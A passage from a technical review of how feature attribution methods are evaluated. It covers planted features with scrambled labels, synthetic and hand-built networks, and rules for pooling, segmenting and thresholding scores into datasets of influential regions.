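A feature planted in the training images can predict the label perfectly without the model relying on it. For example, if a cancer centre prints a timestamp on its X-rays and most of its patients have cancer, a model trained on these X-rays might learn to use the timestamp, or it might learn to recognise tumours and ignore the timestamp. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. The dataset's creators had concluded that a correct heatmap should mark only the background, but a model trained on it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

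Zhou and colleagues remove the other clues in two steps:

1. They scramble the labels. Each image keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one.
2. They plant a feature that follows the new labels, for instance a watermark on every image now labelled positive and on no others.

A model that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

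With r = 0.5 this is 50%, because the image's original content no longer carries information about the label. A model whose expected accuracy is above p* must be using the watermark. A model could exceed p* on a finite test set by luck, but with 200 images and r = 0.5, the chance of reaching even 60% without the watermark is about 0.3%.

The correct region needs some care. A model can recognise a negative image by its missing watermark, in which case it relied on the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place that the planting could have altered under any label, and measure the share of the total score that falls in this region F:

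share(F) = Σ_{i in F} |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

They trained 100 image networks (ResNet-34) with r = 0.5 on pairs of easily confused bird species. The planted feature was blur, dimming, a colour shift, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these the share should have been close to 100%. The five methods tested were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None achieved this consistently. The SHAP version did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. Heatmaps often marked a watermark better where it was present than where it was missing.

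High accuracy guarantees that these networks used the planted feature, but not that they used nothing else. Suppose the watermark gives the positive class a lead of 10 logits, its absence gives the negative class a lead of 10, and the bird's colouring shifts the result by up to 3 either way. The network is always right, but in some images the colouring supplies 3 of the 13 logits, and a faithful heatmap would give it 23% of the total score. Zhou and colleagues argue that such distractions are small because they can explain errors on at most 5% of images, but this only covers distractions strong enough to change the answer. Some of the 31% that SHAP placed elsewhere may therefore have been correct. It is harder to defend a method that gives the planted region a share of the score close to the region's share of the image.

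The guarantee is weaker when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.8, a network with perfect accuracy must use the watermark, but it may also use the bird. Zhou and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the two from the accuracy each makes possible. The watermark's share must be at least 1.5 − r, so any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable here.

They also applied the procedure to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A small recurrent network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights as attribution scores. Over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention on average, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. One plausible reason is that the recurrent layers had already passed information about each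 article on to neighbouring words, so attending to those words was enough.

### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim's BAM dataset tests a scoring method by comparing a feature's scores across two models, so nobody needs to know how important the feature is in absolute terms. They cut out ten kinds of objects and pasted them into ten kinds of scenes, with 1,000 images per combination. Then they trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog in a bamboo forest should matter a lot to the first model and little to the second, so a good method should give the dog much higher scores for the first.

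| Test images | Accuracy of the object model | Accuracy of the scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each model fails without its own kind of evidence and does well without the other kind. This supports the relative claim well, but it doesn't prove that the scene model ignores objects. Zhou and colleagues object that a model may fail on the altered images because they are unlike the training data. The design guarantees only that objects carry no information about the scene, because every kind of object appears equally often in every kind of scene.

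Yang and Kim use three measures:

- The contrast between models is the average score of the object's pixels in the object model minus their average score in the scene model.
- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene model's heatmap gives the pasted object a lower score than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions give about 50%.
- Input independence uses a dog-like patch that they optimised to leave the model's outputs almost unchanged. It is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the region's score by less than 10%.

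Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the heatmap methods. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two measures, though the plain gradient had low contrast. For most other methods, including Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the optimised dog raised the region's score considerably in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim suspect this happens because of the multiplication by the input, in which the dog is highly visible.

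The last result depends on the assumption that a model isn't using the patch if its output doesn't change. If some pixels of the patch add 5 to a logit and others subtract 5, the output stays the same although the model uses both. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so in this case even a faithful heatmap would become brighter at the patch.

### Disconnecting parts of the image

Another approach is to change the network's wiring so that some regions cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, started from an older test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a square. For the class of one photograph, the test measures

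L = positive scores inside that photograph / positive scores in the whole square

Uniform scores give L = 0.25. The test can mislead because the network processes the whole square. If two of the photographs show similar dogs, the second dog can raise the score for the first, and a heatmap that marks both may be right.

In DiFull, Rao and colleagues' alternative, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classification step, so the output for the top-left photograph has no connection to the other three. Covering those three with grey wouldn't remove the connection, because the shape and position of a covered area are also information. Rao and colleagues put a second image of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner, which reveals methods that mark anything resembling the class.

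They computed 2,000 heatmaps per method for two ImageNet classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet-152. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM, applied to the final layer as usual, marked both images of the repeated class because it applies one weight per feature map to the whole grid, including the unconnected corner. RISE, which combines the results of many random masks, did poorly because irrelevant pixels often share a mask with relevant ones.

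Any nonzero score on a disconnected photograph is an error. A perfect result is much weaker evidence that a method works, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero, so any method that multiplies by this gradient passes even if its scores inside the connected photograph are noise. In the older test, where all four photographs remain connected, most of the same methods placed positive scores outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it. DiFull can't show whether those scores were noise or real influence. It also doesn't test how well a method ranks pixels within a photograph, which a dataset of influential regions depends on.

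When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to the final layer instead of the pixels, both located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in the older test therefore came from explaining only the last part of the network. A fair comparison of candidate reference methods has to test each one at the layer where it will produce the stored scores.

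### Removing whole parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created *FunnyBirds*, a set of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because a program draws the birds, it can also draw one without its beak and show the background that was behind it. The training images include birds with missing parts, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain, so these test images aren't unfamiliar to the model. The importance of a part is

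importance = f(bird) − f(bird without the part)

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the score that *FunnyBirds* derives from such removals. This score combines how well an explanation covers the necessary parts, how closely the parts' scores follow the changes in output, and whether the explanation marks the right parts when the class being explained changes.

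The experimenter measures these changes on the model itself, so they are valid even if the model has low accuracy. The experimenter then assumes that each change equals the part's importance. This is leave-one-out attribution applied to parts, so it undervalues parts that can replace each other, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species. It also doesn't show which pixels of the beak mattered.

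In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes of the birds, time series made from their outlines, and tables of numbers. On the silhouettes, LIME distinguished important from random locations well (0.93, where 0.5 is chance). However, its scores overlapped with the correct distribution of importance by only 0.29 out of 1, as it located the bird but not the parts that mattered.

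In the tables, the plain gradient reached an overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for LIME. But the correct answer there was the change in output when one feature fell by a single step out of 100, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients instead measures the change from a baseline of zero. An evaluation on synthetic data can therefore still be circular if the experimenter defines importance in the same way as one of the methods being tested.

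Domeniconi and colleagues use a simpler design. They place circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded picture-book scenes, with the same range of backgrounds for every class. Their models reach about 99% accuracy, so they infer that the decisions depend on the shapes and treat the shape's pixels as the correct region. The inference is reasonable, but as in the watermark example, an uninformative background can still shift the logits. A model may also recognise a triangle by one corner, and then a heatmap covering the whole triangle would get full marks despite including pixels the model didn't use.

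### Building the network by hand

All the designs so far use trained networks, so some doubt remains about what the networks learned. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights themselves. Their networks compute known functions, such as a weighted sum, a logical OR, or a rule by which one feature cancels another. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table shows the mean squared difference between the actual and expected scores, so lower is better.

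| Method | Weighted sum, built by hand | Cancelling features, built by hand | Cancelling features, trained | Logical OR, built by hand | Logical OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
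| LIME, linear | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

Every method in the table handles the weighted sum. Cancelling features are harder for gradient-based methods, because the cancellation reduces the gradients inside the hand-built network to zero, so both features get a score of zero.

Even when we know exactly what a network computes, there is more than one way to divide credit among its inputs. For the formula 6 · max(a, b) + 3c − d, region B's score ranged from 0 to 5.4 depending on the method. Lee and colleagues derive their expected scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so a method that divides credit by another rule loses points even if it describes the network correctly. The safest part of such an answer key is the list of inputs that have no effect.

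The tests can also reveal programming errors. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where the error should have been close to zero. Lee and colleagues traced this to a bug in Captum, a popular software library, which applied a correction to the probabilities instead of the logits. When the correction was applied to the logits, the error was zero.

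For language models, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B to answer with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word. In the version that responded most reliably, leave-one-out occlusion put the entire score on the trigger. Sampled Shapley values put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. The methods ranked in the same order in a less reliable version, but occlusion put only 8% of the score on the trigger. This may be partly because a model that responds less consistently to the trigger also relies on other words. The task also suits occlusion unusually well, because a single word decides the answer and no other word can replace it.

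*WOMBAT*, by Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), combines hand-built networks with real data. Each of its 14 networks takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and detects one chemical group. Matuszek and colleagues tested every network on molecules containing its group and on more than five million without it, and found no errors. They take the group's atoms as the correct region and score a heatmap by the probability that it ranks a random atom from the group above a random atom outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

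Each network had two alternative final steps that lead to the same yes-or-no answers. One takes a maximum over the atoms, and the other levels off at 1. Switching from the first to the second lowered the average score of gradient × input from 0.971 to 0.500 and raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.971 to 0.999. The gradient is zero where the output has levelled off, a problem that Integrated Gradients avoids. With the maximum, if a molecule contains several copies of the group, the gradient reaches only one of them.

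Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt one network with extra layers that pass redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. The rebuilt network still answered correctly on the million molecules they checked, but Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of them, compared with every molecule for the original network. These signals affect the output at the artificial points that Integrated Gradients uses between the baseline and the molecule, even though they don't change the answer for a real molecule.

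### Whether the results carry over

Nearly all of these models are small, and the inputs are simpler than ordinary photographs or conversations. Yang and Kim concede that a method that does well on BAM may still fail on real images. They argue that failure is more informative, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Lee and colleagues add that their networks isolate behaviour that real models also show, such as one feature changing the effect of another. They say that only a synthetic model can be guaranteed to follow the intended rule.

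The argument from failure is good but has exceptions. Gradient × input had an error of 3.287 on the hand-built OR network and 0.066 on the trained one. With cancelling features, Integrated Gradients did much worse than sampled Shapley values on the hand-built network but slightly better on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so some of the gradient remains. A failure on a hand-built network may therefore be due to its unusual wiring. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the trained networks learned the rule only approximately and the expected scores may not fit them exactly.

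Success on one network is even less likely to carry over to another. The *WOMBAT* results show that a method can do well on one network and badly on another that gives the same answers, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods. They make no claim about how common the failures are in trained networks. The evidence for transfer between similar networks is better. Rao and colleagues found that the same methods improved towards the later layers in all seven convolutional networks they tried. But blurring the gradient × input heatmap, which worked on VGG19, didn't help on networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activity.

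The test is also harder to interpret across architectures. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to recognise shapes on uninformative backgrounds. Three gradient-based methods put about 95% of the score on the shape for the convolutional network and about 70% for the transformer. The test can't show whether the methods work less well on transformers or the transformer used the background more.

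Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested a new attribution method on synthetic and real tables. On three synthetic tasks, its scores had the highest rank correlation with the correct scores among five methods, for example 0.534 compared with 0.466 for SHAP when features interacted. On real data, it came last on a dataset about incomes and third on one about credit-card defaults. This is weak evidence that success on synthetic data doesn't transfer to real data, because the two kinds of test measured different things. The synthetic tests judged individual explanations, while the real ones averaged the scores over the whole dataset, removed the top features and retrained the model. The five methods also performed very similarly on the real data, and Katakam was testing his own method.

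A test that closely resembles the intended use requires less extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues recommend trying the method on models that are guaranteed to use certain features before explaining the real model. For the film-review classifier, that would mean retraining a copy of BERT on scrambled labels with a planted word, then running the scoring method on it with the same input units, baseline and output as in the planned dataset. When retraining is impractical, a researcher can plant hints in the prompts instead, as Li and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. In both cases, the correct answer is a single strong cue. A method that ranks this cue first may still misorder ten weaker words, and in an ordinary review that order determines which words enter the dataset.

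## Deciding which regions of one input count as influential

An attribution method gives one score per input unit, but the dataset has to store a region. Researchers usually pool small units into larger ones, rank them by score and keep those above a cutoff. The choices made at each step can change the stored region even if the original scores stay the same.

As an example, take a photograph divided into 16 cells, whose attribution scores sum to 1:

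| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

### Pooling scores

Single pixels and word fragments are rarely useful regions. For example, a language model may receive "Catalonia" as "Catal" and "onia", and *DePass* (2025) notes that the score of such a word can be spread over its fragments.

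The obvious ways to pool the scores are to add them or average them. Suppose a segmentation program treats the six cells at the top left (rows 1 and 2, columns 1 to 3) as one segment and the bottom-right cell as another. The large segment has a sum of 0.67 and a mean of 0.11, while the small one has 0.22 for both, so the large segment ranks first by sum and the small one ranks first by mean. Sums favour large segments because they add up many weak scores, while means favour small segments because few or no low scores dilute a high one.

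In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) pool scores for models that read documents as text, layout and image. They sum each group's scores, then scale down the sums of larger groups in proportion to their size, so the sum for a three-token word is divided by three. This ranks groups in the same order as the mean would. They say that research on explaining document models offers no principled guidelines for such choices. One argument for unscaled sums is that they preserve completeness, so a researcher can still say what share of the output a segment accounts for.

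*Learning to Explain* (2026) scores a word by the highest score among its fragments. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores a sentence by the average over its tokens. The choice doesn't always matter much. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pooled token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt, and found the same overall trend with sums and maxima. But the top-ranked example can still change in some prompts even when the overall trend doesn't.

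Gradient methods also require pooling within a token, because they score every number in its embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If a token's embedding had two numbers, with scores of 3 and −3, the mean would be 0 and the norm 4.24. The norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it.

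The choice between signed and absolute scores also matters for whole regions. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) describe an image of a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the "cat" output from nearly 0 to 1, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. The cat's scores should therefore sum to about 1 and the dog's to about −0.4. A researcher who ranks regions by signed scores would store only the cat, while one who ranks them by absolute scores might store both. Signed scores suit a dataset of evidence for the prediction, and absolute scores suit a dataset of everything that affected it. The choice has to match what the tested explanation is supposed to identify.

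### Drawing the boundaries

A fixed grid is simple and gives every cell the same area, but it cuts through objects. *Superpixels* are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so they follow visible edges. Researchers can also use boundaries from outside the image. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) try an anatomical atlas as well as grids and superpixels. The atlas regions differ in size, but each one corresponds to the same part of the brain in every scan.

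Superpixels work less well for documents, where the meaning depends on text and layout. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms, and explained its predictions with LIME. The rank correlation between repeated runs, which they used to measure how stable the explanations were, was 0.43 with Quickshift superpixels, 0.79 with SLIC superpixels, 0.93 with boxes around pieces of text and 0.98 with a plain 4-by-4 grid. The number of segments explains part of the difference, since LIME needs more samples to rank more segments. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, the correlation fell to 0.62.

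Many of these pages carry an identification code that reveals the document type. When LIME used text boxes, it ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five segments on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues think the superpixels merge the small code with the background. But they picked the 15 pages by the text-box ranking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often superpixels find a code that text boxes miss. Still, a dataset built with SLIC would have left out the code on most of these 15 pages.

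For ordinary photographs, the choice of segmentation algorithm may matter less. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) presents a classifier that selects superpixels before making a prediction. Replacing SLIC with another algorithm that produced a similar number of segments lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to 94.0% and its localisation score from 69.3% to 67.7%.

But segmentation can matter more than the scoring formula. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, masking and scoring on three older image networks. They measured how much longer a prediction lasted when they covered the lowest-scoring pixels first than when they covered the highest-scoring ones first. With thousands of random masks, four scoring formulas averaged between 24.0% and 25.8%. Segmentation and smoothing the scores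 across segment borders both had larger effects. The formula did matter with only 50 random masks. LIME and SHAP then averaged 6.8%, while two simpler formulas averaged 16.0%.

With a hierarchy, the segments don't have to be fixed in advance. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring areas, preferring pairs that are small and similar in colour, to build a tree with the whole image at the top. It then works down the tree, always splitting the part with the highest total score, until it reaches a limit of, say, 500 model runs. This gives fine segments where the evidence is and coarse ones elsewhere. The older SHAP procedure does the same with rectangles that it cuts in half, and it usually needs more cuts to isolate an object. Both methods can overlook a part in which strong positive and negative scores cancel out, because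 its low total makes it unlikely to be split.

### Where to stop

After ranking the units, the researcher needs a rule for how many to keep. The table below shows the results of applying six rules to the grid and to a flat map in which all 16 cells have the same score.

| Rule | Cells kept | Share of total score | Cells kept from a flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top three cells | 3 | 64% | 3, chosen arbitrarily |
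| The top quarter of the input | 4 | 74% | 4, chosen arbitrarily |
| At least half the maximum score | 2 | 52% | 16 |
| Enough cells for 80% of the positive score | 5 | 82% | 13, chosen arbitrarily |
| At least 20% above the average score | 5 | 82% | 0 |
| Stop when the next score is under 10% of the running total | 5 | 82% | 11, chosen arbitrarily |

Selecting a fixed number of top-scoring parts of the input is easy to understand and makes regions comparable in size, but those parts can hold very different shares of the total score. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found this for features inside a language model, where the top 100 held 75% to 85% of the total score in most layers but only about 30% in the first. Similarly, the same number of words may hold most of the score in a short text but much less in a long one. Selecting a fixed share of the input adjusts for length, but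 it may select too much when a long review depends on one word.

The half-of-maximum rule depends heavily on the highest score. If the top cell had scored 0.50 instead of 0.30, the rule would have dropped the cell that scored 0.22, even though its own score hadn't changed.

Negative scores can distort rules based on each region's share of the total. If three regions score 5, 4 and −8, the total is 1, and the first region's share is 500%. Counting only positive scores avoids this. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) instead take absolute values in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*. This would let a region that opposes the prediction into the dataset.

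They also study when the number of selected units stays the same from run to run, since methods such as LIME return slightly different scores each time. The number is stable if the running total is well above the threshold after the last selected unit is added and well below it one unit earlier. In the grid, the total is 0.74 after four cells and 0.82 after five, so an 80% threshold leaves a margin of only 0.02. By their formula, the rule is sure to keep five cells in at least 95% of runs if each of the five scores has a standard deviation below about 0.0014. A 78% threshold has a margin of 0.04 on both sides and allows twice that deviation. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and always sum to 1, which can't both be true of scores that vary, so these figures are only a guide, but the advice to avoid thresholds close to a running total is still sound.

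The last two rules in the table come from other uses of attribution. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) keeps features that score at least 20% above the score each would have if all were equally important. The 20% is a judgement, and the paper leaves testing other values to future work. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (2026) stops when the next score is negligible compared with the running total. Its example threshold is 1%, which would keep all nine non-zero cells in the grid.

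A threshold that works for one attribution method may be wrong for another. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) turned heatmaps into boxes around objects and looked for the share of the total score that gave the best boxes. The best share was 10% for the plain gradient, 70% for Grad-CAM and 95% for the paper's own method. These values were chosen to match what people had outlined, but they show that the top 80% of the score can cover a small region with one method and most of the picture with another.

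The threshold can also apply to each input separately or to the whole dataset. *ADAG* (2026) compared the two for highlighting tokens in examples that a language model then described. The best descriptions came from a percentile threshold set so that at least one piece of text was highlighted. A single cut-off for raw scores is especially risky with XRAI, whose values can't be compared between inputs, according to *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022).

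### Letting the scores set the number

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, treat the scores along a sentence as a signal with peaks. They keep a token if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and above the sentence's average.

Suppose the words of "a sometimes tedious and overlong film" score 0.02, 0.20, 0.45, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.10. The average is 0.17, so the peak rule keeps "tedious" and "overlong". Selecting the two highest-scoring words would instead keep "tedious" and "sometimes". The peak rule treats neighbouring high scores as part of the same piece of evidence, so it finds more of the separate pieces but may store only part of each.

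Kamp and colleagues tested this by comparing six attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each word that at least one method selected, they computed the share of methods that selected it, and then averaged these shares. For two methods, this average ranges from 0.5, when they have no selected words in common, to 1, when they select the same words.

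The dynamic rule mainly helped the two methods that disagreed most with the others. For gradient × input, agreement was 0.10 higher than when selecting one word, 0.02 higher than with four and 0.01 higher than with five. For Integrated Gradients, the largest gain was 0.04. Neither method gained over fixed selections of more than five words. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, whereas people had marked about four. Longer selections overlap more by chance, which accounts for some of the extra agreement.

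Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that the methods often selected different words of the same phrase. In a set of two-word phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient nearly always selected the noun, and in almost half of those cases gradient × input selected the determiner. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared whole phrases, counting a phrase as selected if any of its tokens was. With the dynamic rule, average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. They estimated that random selections would score 0.54 and 0.57.

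That estimate assumes four selected tokens, though the dynamic rule usually selects more. They also ran a fairer test, shuffling each method's scores within the sentence and applying the same rule. Averaged over the six methods, agreement between the original and shuffled selections was about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The real advantage over chance was therefore about 0.03 in both cases, which removes most of the apparent benefit of comparing phrases. Integrated Gradients agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores.

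Part of the problem was that negative scores lowered the average, so weak peaks could exceed it. When Kamp and colleagues required a peak to exceed the average of the positive scores only, the selection for Integrated Gradients shrank from 7.3 tokens to 3.5, and every method agreed more with the others than with its shuffled version. This is the better rule, though the evidence comes from one small model and one task, and agreement between methods doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

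### Starting from regions

XRAI chooses among candidate regions rather than thresholding pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues segment the image six times at different scales, which gives them overlapping segments from small to large. They compute Integrated Gradients from a black and a white baseline, then repeatedly add the segment with the highest score per unit of area:

gain(segment) = sum of scores of its new pixels / number of new pixels

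In the grid, suppose the candidates are the bottom-right cell, the pair with 0.12 and 0.30, and the six-cell block that contains this pair. Their gains are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.11, so the method adds the single cell first and then the pair. The block now has only four new cells, and its gain falls to 0.06. Since the gain is a mean, a very small segment could be chosen because of one noisy pixel, and Kapishnikov and colleagues discard segments of under 20 pixels.

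One argument for using regions is that Integrated Gradients can give an important pixel a score of zero, while the total for a group of pixels is more reliable. The supporting example is a function of two pixels, where either score may be zero but the sum is always right. However, those two pixels are the entire input, and completeness guarantees the sum only for the entire input, not for one region of a larger image.

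Kapishnikov and colleagues started with a blurred photograph, sharpened the highest-ranked areas first and tracked how quickly ResNet-50's original prediction returned. Ranking single pixels by Integrated Gradients scored 0.575, while XRAI, which pools the same kind of scores into regions, reached 0.749. Grad-CAM did slightly better, at 0.760, although XRAI was ahead on another network. Pooling into regions clearly improved Integrated Gradients, but the results don't establish that XRAI is better than a method like Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth.

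XRAI still adds up scores that an attribution method has computed beforehand. If two regions contain the same evidence, it may select both or neither, depending on how that method divided the credit. *Subset selection* scores whole sets of regions by running the model on them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use this score for image classifiers:

F(S) = p(class | only S visible) + 1 − p(class | S hidden)

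The first term rewards a set of regions that is sufficient for the prediction, and the rest rewards a set that is necessary for it. There are too many sets to try them all, so a greedy search adds the region that raises F the most at each step. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, divide an image into 49 regions. Ranking them all greedily takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 evaluations, and filling the ranking from both ends at once takes 805. An earlier version of the method, *Less is More* (2024), grouped image patches using an existing heatmap. The 2025 version doesn't use one because the heatmap's quality affected the results.

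The table gives the two parts of F for two simple models that each use two regions, assuming the probability is always 0 or 1. Either region is enough for the first model, as with the two views of the dog in the earlier example, while the second model requires both.

| Set | Either is enough: visible + hidden | Both are needed: visible + hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
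| Both regions | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A search using only the first term would miss the second view of the dog, which adds nothing once the first view is visible. It would also miss both regions in the model that needs them together, since neither helps alone. The combined score finds all the relevant regions in both cases but gives the two models the same totals, so a dataset should store the two terms separately to preserve the difference.

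Greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best set, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Less is More*, and its result depends on how the image was divided. They report improvements of 36% and 40% over earlier methods on tests that add or remove the top-ranked regions. These tests closely resemble the quantity that the search maximises, so some improvement is unsurprising.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for the smallest sets of features that lead to the same decision when everything else is missing. They start with all the features and remove them. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) states the conditions for collecting several such sets from one input. The sets don't overlap, each is enough for the decision by itself, none contains a smaller set that is enough, and whatever remains outside them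 all is not enough. For the two models above, this yields two sets of one region when either region is enough, and one set of two regions when both are needed. Recording several sets is therefore the better format for redundant evidence, and an explanation being tested could count as correct if it mentions any one of them.

### Recording the choices

Besides the fields described earlier, the record for each input should include the segmentation and its settings, the pooling rule, the treatment of negative scores and the stopping rule. Others can then use the stored scores to select regions by a different rule without running the model again. The record should also list region size separately, because size varies under most rules and a large region is easier to hit by chance. Researchers can repeat the evaluation with, say, the top 5%, 10% and 20% of each image. If the ranking of the tested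 explanations changes, the original result depended partly on the choice of size.

Ties are common. All pixels in a segment usually share one score, and seven cells of the grid score zero, so keeping 12 cells means picking three of the seven arbitrarily. Pihlgren and Främling break ties in a fixed order, which is reproducible but may always favour, for example, the top left of the image. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues broke ties between words at random. Keeping or dropping all tied units together is safer where the size limit allows it. If two neighbouring words share the highest score, the peak rule drops both because neither exceeds both its neighbours.

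Most stopping rules return a region even when an input has no concentrated evidence, as happened with the flat map. A simple check is to compare the top k units' share of the total score with k/n, their share if all n units scored the same. In the grid, the top three cells hold 64% of the score, compared with 19% in a flat map.

Excluding inputs with flat attribution maps avoids scoring explanations against arbitrary regions, but it also changes what the dataset represents. A map may be flat because the reference method failed or because the model used evidence from all over the input. Achara and colleagues designed their method to detect both diffuse and localised shortcuts, and a dataset without flat maps would contain few examples of diffuse ones. The best compromise is probably to keep these inputs with a label instead of a region, report how many there are and score explanations only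 on the rest.

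## Collecting regions from many inputs into a dataset

The results of any evaluation depend on how the researcher samples inputs for the dataset of influential regions. A random sample of the test data shows how well an explanation does in ordinary use. But if the target model is right 95% of the time, it will make only about 50 mistakes on 1,000 random inputs, and mistakes are often what people most want explained.

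The alternative is to sample correct and incorrect predictions in equal numbers. Suppose an explanation points to the stored region for 80% of correct predictions and 40% of incorrect ones. It scores 60% on the balanced sample, but 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78% on ordinary inputs, where 95% of predictions are correct. Both figures are valid, and anyone can convert one into the other if the dataset gives the sampling rates. A dataset limited to correct, confident predictions, as *Unifying VXAI* recommends, couldn't be used to test whether an explanation reveals why a model went wrong.

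### From photographs to groups of segments

Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, describe a pipeline that covers sampling, scoring and grouping. They built it to compare two image classifiers by the image segments that influence each one most. For a class such as "sunflower", it works as follows:

1. Sample 100 photographs for each model, 25 from each cell of the confusion matrix: true positives, true negatives, false positives (other flowers that the model calls sunflowers) and false negatives.
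2. Cut each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid.
3. Rank the 16 segments with XRAI, using scores from Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients designed to reduce noise. Keep the top five.
4. Compute Shapley values for these five, with blur as the baseline. Schoop and colleagues avoid grey because the model may never have seen greyed-out areas, or may associate grey with a class.
5. Pool the 500 segments from each model and convert each segment into an embedding with a third network, Inception-V2 trained on ImageNet.
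6. Group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that looks for k centres and assigns each segment to the nearest one. The user chooses k.

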